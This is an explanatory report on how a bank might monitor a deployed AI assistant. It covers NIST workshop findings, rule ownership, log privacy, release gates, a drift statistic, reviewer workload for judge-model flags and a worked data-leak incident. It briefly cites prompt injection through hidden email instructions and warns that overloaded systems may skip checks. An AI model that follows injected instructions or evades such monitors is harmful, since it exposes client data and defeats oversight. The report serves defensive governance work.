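NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues describe the participants as about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team separately collected 87 papers for review, starting with 23 and finding the rest through references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way.

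| Category | Question | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Portfolio summaries contain the right figures |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | Answers arrive on time during busy periods |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with high-quality output? | Advisers can tell which file a figure came from |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in an email have no effect |
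| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Contractors receive no client data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Clients make better financial decisions over many years |

Compliance and operational monitoring received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers, but this does not establish that deployers neglect compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A case like EchoLeak could appear under security even though it would breach data-access rules. The choice of participants may also have affected how much attention compliance received. At the large workshop, about 84 people identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing more than one role.

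The difficulties with compliance were mostly about what to check. Participants described policies that are complicated and changing, and that also differ between countries, according to research cited in the publication. One participant said that many organisations do not watch for violations of their terms of service, such as the use of a modified model to produce sexual images of children. Another asked how anyone could trust a company to monitor its own compliance, given how many compliance failures occur. This doubt also applies to IBM's governance figures, since the organisations described their own controls.

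Other problems affected every category. Participants had no agreed standards for monitoring and did not know which commercial tools anyone had assessed. They asked whether teams had established a normal level of performance, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when results moved too far from it. Teams often lacked a reliable set of correct answers to compare with live output. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a system detected an anomaly.

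Some of the proposed remedies have drawbacks that a deployer may overlook. One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Adding human reviewers raises costs, and the reviewers may not keep up as use grows. Keeping more detailed logs can infringe users' privacy. Participants also disagreed about, or had not settled, how often to check the system, who should check it and who must fix any problems found.

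Workshop comments cannot show how common these problems are. NIST did not record the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. Workshop participants probably know more about monitoring than the average deployer, so it is significant that even they had no agreed methods.

NIST AI 800-4 documents problems and open questions but does not set a sample size, a schedule or an acceptable violation rate. NIST was still inviting comments on how best to support organisations that monitor deployed systems when it published the document. A deployer should therefore check for newer NIST guidance before setting its own limits, and record which version it used.

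## The operations plan

The bank has to choose its own sample sizes, schedule and limits, and write them into its operations plan. It can borrow much of the plan's structure from NIST's *Manage*, which lists suggested actions for the Manage function of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is updating the framework and will then revise these suggestions.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies revised in April 2026, adds inventories, responsibilities and audits. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, although the agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls for whatever it excludes through their own risk management. By contrast, Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines in October 2026 that cover all forms of AI and take effect in stages in 2027 and 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines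 on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

| Part of the plan | What the bank records | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Models, data, tools and their versions | Federal Reserve, NIST |
| Rules by group | Permissions and conduct rules for each user group | US health-privacy rules; Uber's policy for each agent |
| Owners | One named person for each rule | Federal Reserve |
| Logs | Requests, decisions, model versions, agents' actions | FINRA |
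| Sampling | How many conversations people read from each group | Pinterest's weighted samples |
| Thresholds | The limit for each measure and the response to crossing it | NIST |
| Human review | Who reads flagged and random conversations | Practice at Uber and Stanford |
| Incident response | Who may switch off what, and whom to inform | NIST |
| Rollback | The last approved configuration | Uber's policy versions |
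| Retirement | What to delete, what to keep and who keeps it | NIST |

### Inventory, rules and owners

The bank's AI inventory has to cover the main model, the guard, the judge, the prompts, each document collection and the software that imports files into it, and each tool with the credentials it uses. This follows NIST's mapping of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which links the AI inventory to the standard's items on data, tools, computing and staff. The judge is easy to forget because users never see it. FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI for supervision consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, and that would apply to a judge that grades the broker-dealer's conversations.

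The inventory also records the assistant's intended purposes. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala et al., 2025) describes an IBM prototype that uses a description of the intended use to detect prompts outside it. Its best detector correctly classified 86% of invented prompts as inside or outside software development. If a detector at the bank wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary conversations, it would raise about 5,600 false alarms a day. The bank could still use it to produce a weekly count of unusual topics for the legal department to look into.

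The second part of the plan is a table of rules. An excerpt might look like this.

| Rule | Branch staff | Advisers | Contractors | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client portfolios | Closed | Open | Closed | Head of client data |
| Facts about investment products | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Head of investment compliance |
| Recommendation for a particular client | Blocked | Draft for the adviser to review | Blocked | Head of investment compliance |
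| Assessing a borrower | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Head of legal |

The owner approves changes to the wording and decides borderline cases, including when a reviewer asks whether something counts as a violation. Exceptions need an end date. For example, a trainee's permission to draft recommendations under supervision should expire automatically unless the owner renews it.

The owner of a rule should not be a manager whose results improve when more people use the assistant. The Federal Reserve asks for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make a similar point about thresholds in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on weighing the benefits of a deployed model against its costs and risks. They argue that the system's operator should not set the limits alone, because it gains from looser ones, and that it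 should at least publish the reasons for them.

They also separate failures that can justifiably be given a price from failures that need a hard limit. At the bank, a false denial wastes a few minutes of an adviser's time, which the bank can weigh against the cost of a better guard. Leaks of client data have a maximum rate that the bank must not exceed, whatever it would save elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues want such limits to hold for each affected group as well as on average.

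### Logs and the privacy of staff

The log the bank uses to count violations also records what its employees don't know and sometimes what worries them, such as when a cashier asks how sick pay works after surgery. Staff can fairly object that this is surveillance, and the bank can address only part of that objection through the log's design.

The bank can start with checks that involve no staff conversations, namely searches from test accounts, comparisons of roles with personnel records, and reruns of the regression set. For the other checks, it could keep two separate records. The first contains a code in place of the user's name, the user group, the time, the versions in use, the documents retrieved, the guardrails' decisions and any tool calls. The second contains the text of the conversation.

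Suppose the bank deletes the text after 30 days, unless a reviewer has confirmed a violation or the law requires longer retention, and keeps the first record for a year. If an engineer discovers in June that a permission has been wrong since February, the first record still shows which users received which documents. But without the text, the bank can't regrade old conversations when a rule changes. It could keep a small random sample for this purpose, with names and account numbers masked.

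Replacing names with codes does not make the log anonymous. Timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. For example, only one contractor may have been working in a given building on Sunday night. Monitoring by user group makes this worse, since a conversation is easier to trace to one person in a group of 200 than in a workforce of 10,000. Reviewers should therefore see the user's group but not the code. Recovering a name should require approval from two people and be recorded in a separate log.

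The plan should also rule out using the log for appraisals. Doing so could make the judge a high-risk system under the AI Act. Before launch, the bank should show staff representatives what it records, who reads the records, when it deletes them and how an employee can dispute a recorded violation. Some countries require more. German works councils, for example, have a say in whether and how an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Consultation also helps because employees who distrust the log may take their questions to personal chatbot accounts, which the bank cannot monitor. Some employees will still mind that a stranger sometimes reads what they type.

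### What runs when

The interval between checks determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. A nightly search can leave a wrong permission open for up to a day, and a quarterly review of the permission table can leave a rule that is too generous in place for up to three months.

| When | Check | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | Permission checks, guardrails, log entry | More than 0.5% of checks in an hour give no usable decision |
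| Every day | Forbidden searches from a test account in each group | Any forbidden document |
| Every day | Roles compared with the personnel department's list | Any mismatch |
| Every day | The judge grades all conversations and people read its flags | Any confirmed leak of client data |
| Every day | People read 200 random contractor conversations and 50 from each other group | The cumulative chart reaches its limit |
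| Every day | 50 cases from the regression set | More changed outcomes than in repeated runs of an unchanged system |
| Each change | Full regression set and forbidden searches for every group | Any failed requirement blocks the release |
| Each quarter | Staged attacks and a practice rollback | An attack succeeds, or the rollback takes longer than planned |
| Each quarter | Judge and reviewers tested on known cases | Error rates worse than the plan assumes |
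| Each quarter | Owners review rules, intended uses and deletion of old logs | A permission nobody can justify, or text past its deletion date |

The figures are the bank's own choices. NIST recommends staged attacks at a set interval, for example, but does not specify the interval.

The plan must also cover busy days. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may switch off a check or shorten the material it reads. The bank should decide in advance which features to suspend first, such as long summaries, so that nobody disables a guardrail to speed up answers.

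### The release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that an update has to pass before users get it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe one for hosted language models. It has three parts:

1. The deployer writes behavioural contracts, which are specific requirements with measurable limits.
2. It sorts its regression set by type of risk, runs each case several times and scores each type separately.
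3. If any type misses its limit, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed the problem and corrected it or chosen a fallback.

In their example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations. A single average could hide security violations behind good database results. The bank's contracts might require that no contractor receives any text from a portfolio, that the assistant refuses at least 95% of branch requests for recommendations, and that at least 95% of advisers' legitimate requests succeed. Without the last requirement, an assistant that refused everything would pass.

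Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand, using 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Tasks involving databases and authentication stayed stable across versions, while tasks with structured output changed more. One function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. With only three to five runs per prompt, the difference could also have been random variation. They acknowledge choosing their limits by intuition and leave open how many runs are enough.

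Suppose the limit is 95% and the bank runs 100 independent tests. An update with a true success rate of 97% would fail the gate about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time. With 400 tests, these error rates fall to about 1% and 7%. Repeating the same 100 questions four times helps less, because a model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again.

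The gate can block only updates that the bank controls. Chishti and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in August 2025 that included misrouting up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The interface customers used did not change, so they had no update to block. For such changes, the bank relies on the daily cases instead of the gate, and a failure triggers a switch to a fallback.

Urgent security repairs are another exception. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The assistant's owner could run only the access tests before releasing the repair with investment drafting switched off, then finish the other tests the same day. Ordinary updates that pass the gate should still run in shadow mode, as they do at Uber, before they reach every user.

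### What the drift statistic measures and misses

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple number for comparing two versions of a system:

*D* = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome].

The outcome is the type of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or carrying out an action. To estimate *D*, the bank sends its regression set to both versions and divides the number of requests whose outcome changed by the total. If 20 of 500 outcomes change, *D* is 4%.

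*D* can reveal changes that don't show up in the refusal rate. Suppose the new version answers ten requests that the old one refused, and refuses ten that the old one answered. The refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 4% and the bank has 20 cases to inspect.

A high *D* isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may have corrected old mistakes. Some outcomes also vary between runs of the same version, so the bank should compare the 4% with the *D* it gets from repeated runs of an unchanged assistant.

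Abbas and colleagues point out that *D* cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version gave an adviser the correct dividend and the new one gives the wrong figure, both outcomes count as "answered". *D* also doesn't compare either version with the rules, so a request adds nothing to *D* if both versions give the Okafor portfolio to a contractor. And it weights all changes equally, so 20 new refusals of holiday questions produce the same 4% as 20 new leaks. The bank should therefore calculate *D* for each user group, have people read the changed cases, and use the contracts to decide whether to release the new version.

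### How much people have to read

The bank's judge, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, produces about 862 flags a day. At three minutes each, reviewers need 43 hours to read them. Raising the specificity to 99.8% cuts this to about 144 flags and seven hours, and reviewers find the same number of violations.

| | 98% specificity | 99.8% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 862 | 144 |
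| Real violations among them | 64 | 64 |
| Reading time | 43 hours | 7 hours |
| Reading time per violation found | 40 minutes | 7 minutes |

The daily random sample of 300 conversations adds 15 hours of review. If a reviewer can read attentively for five hours a day, the bank needs 12 reviewers with the first judge and five with the second. The figure of three minutes per conversation is an assumption. The bank should time its own reviewers, because a long adviser conversation with a portfolio attached could easily take ten.

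The review queue soon becomes unusable if there are too few reviewers. If the bank can read only 600 of the 862 flags raised each day, it will have more than 5,000 unread flags after 20 days, and some of them will be leaks. It would do better to read every flag that involves client data and a random share of the others.

One way to raise specificity is to have a second judge reread only the flagged conversations. Suppose it clears 90% of the false flags but also 10% of the real ones. About 138 flags remain, which again take seven hours to review, but the number of missed violations rises from 16 to 22 a day. The owner of each rule has to decide whether the extra misses are acceptable. They may be for investment remarks, but a missed leak of client data is more serious.

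Reviewers' accuracy matters as well as how much they read. With the first judge, about 13 of every 14 flags are false, and a reviewer who has dismissed 13 in a row may dismiss the next one too. Reviewers may also accept a false flag, because even experts tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, according to research cited by Abbas and colleagues. To help prevent both errors, the bank can mix flagged and random conversations in one queue and hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

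### Cost and paperwork

Rao and colleagues report that some workshop participants expected organisations to avoid monitoring because of its cost. Abbas and colleagues' formula for the expected cost of a request helps to show where the money goes:

cost = *c*ᵢ + *q*ᵣ*c*ᵣ + *q*ₕ*c*ₕ + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ.

Here *c*ᵢ is the cost of the first answer, *q*ᵣ and *q*ₕ are the chances of a retry and of human review, *c*ᵣ and *c*ₕ are their costs, and *p*ₖ and *L*ₖ are the probability and the damage of each failure that has a price. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, reading one flag costs €2. Reviewing flags then costs 4.3 cents per conversation with the first judge and 0.7 cents with the second. The bank could pay up to 3.6 cents more per conversation for the second judge and still save money, if it catches as many violations.

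Less important systems need less monitoring. The Federal Reserve matches the depth of oversight to how much a bank relies on a model and what the bank uses it for. For an unimportant model, it may be enough to keep it in an inventory, watch its performance and note what would make it important. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about the staff canteen needs an inventory entry and someone to check whether a department has connected it to personnel files.

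Organisations can also share controls between systems. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* reports that researchers interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations and concluded that a separate set of controls for every AI application is unsustainable. One approach they describe is to build controls into shared platforms for data, models and agents. If the bank's next assistant uses the same sign-in, permission checks and log, its team has to write only new rules and test cases. However, a fault in the shared permission check affects every assistant at once.

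Paperwork is a harder problem because it can look like diligence. A new framework for US financial firms has 230 control objectives, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The framework sorts them by how far a firm has adopted AI, and the US Treasury describes it as suitable for institutions of different sizes. A small compliance team could still spend a year documenting its controls without reading any of the model's conversations. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* sensibly saves work by letting organisations use an existing risk register if it tracks risks, remedies and owners well enough.

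Targets can do similar damage. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the bank judges its reviewers by how many flags they close, they will close flags quickly. Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to find. Response times are easier to collect than cases of bad advice, so the dashboard tends to show mostly response times.

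The best protection against empty procedures is to test the monitors themselves. Each quarter, an auditor could plant 50 invented violations among real conversations and count how many the judge flags and how many the reviewers confirm. This also helps show whether a check that hasn't raised an alarm for a year is broken or has had nothing to catch. Such testing fits the role the Federal Reserve gives internal auditors, who assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and generally don't repeat the work. An auditor could also pick ten past alerts from a check and ask what the bank changed after each. If the bank changed nothing after any of them, it should change the check or drop it.

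### One incident

If the nightly search from the contractor test account returns any page of the Okafor portfolio, the result counts as an incident under the plan, and an alert wakes the engineer on call.

At 02:25 she switches off portfolio search for every group, because branch staff may be affected too. The plan allows her to do this without asking a manager. NIST recommends setting such thresholds, responsibilities and backup arrangements in advance, and working out the effects on other work. The backup here is the ordinary client system, where advisers can open portfolios in the morning. She also blocks access to contractor and branch conversations held since the previous day, because they may still contain portfolio pages. Before anyone starts a repair, she saves the settings, the logs and a copy of the search index.

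To find the cause, the team first repeats the search directly in the document store, without the model. The search still returns the page, which rules out the model, the prompt and the guard. The record of system changes shows that new import software went live at 17:00 on Tuesday. This software had copied 340 portfolios without their access lists, and the store treated a missing list as permission for everyone.

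The team next looks up every retrieval of those 340 files since 17:00 and finds that two contractors and five branch employees received pages about six clients. When the judge grades the same conversations later that morning, it flags only five of the seven, so a team that relied on its flags would have missed two.

The data protection officer decides whom to notify. Under the GDPR, the bank generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the clients if the risk to them is high. The officer counts from 02:10 to be safe and records the reasons for the decision either way. The bank tells the seven employees what happened, asks them to delete any copies and makes clear that they were not at fault.

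The team restores the access lists and makes the store treat files without a list as closed. It then adds a test that imports an invented portfolio without an access list and searches for it as a contractor and as a branch employee. Both searches must return nothing. The release gate had covered models, prompts and permissions but not the import software, so the test now runs whenever that software changes. If the test had been run on Tuesday afternoon, it would have caught the fault before any client data was exposed. The team turns portfolio search back on once the tests of forbidden searches pass for every user group and a software check has confirmed that every portfolio has an access list.

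NIST suggests keeping a database of errors, near misses and incidents with their dates, severity and responses. This incident belongs in that database, and it would have belonged there as a near miss even if no employee had opened a page.

### Rollback and retirement

To undo a bad update, the bank needs the whole previous configuration, including the model snapshot, prompts, guard, policies and settings. If engineers restore only the old model, they may run it with a new prompt that nobody has tested on it. The quarterly practice should measure how long a full rollback takes and confirm that the old snapshot is still available. Since providers withdraw snapshots, the bank also needs a second model that has passed its contracts.

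Rolling back to last month's configuration does not recall a message already sent to a client, and it may restore a policy that a new regulation has since made unlawful. Each policy therefore needs a date after which nobody may restore it.

If a problem has no timely remedy, NIST recommends switching off the component or the whole system, temporarily or permanently. *Governing AI Across its Lifecycle*, guidance from ISACA, an association for IT audit and risk professionals, groups retirement with change and third-party review. Components are usually retired before the assistant is. When the bank replaces its judge, for example, it should have the old and new judges grade the same conversations for a few weeks so it can compare violation rates before and after the switch.

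When the bank retires the assistant, it should first revoke the assistant's credentials, because an attacker could use a forgotten account to read every portfolio. It then deletes the search index, any models tuned on company documents and whatever the assistant has stored about its users. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing deletion, which the bank could do by searching for a few items it knows were there. The bank has to keep some records after the system is gone, such as the broker-dealer's communications and the incident file. These records need a new owner before the project team disbands, since a client may ask two years later who saw her portfolio.
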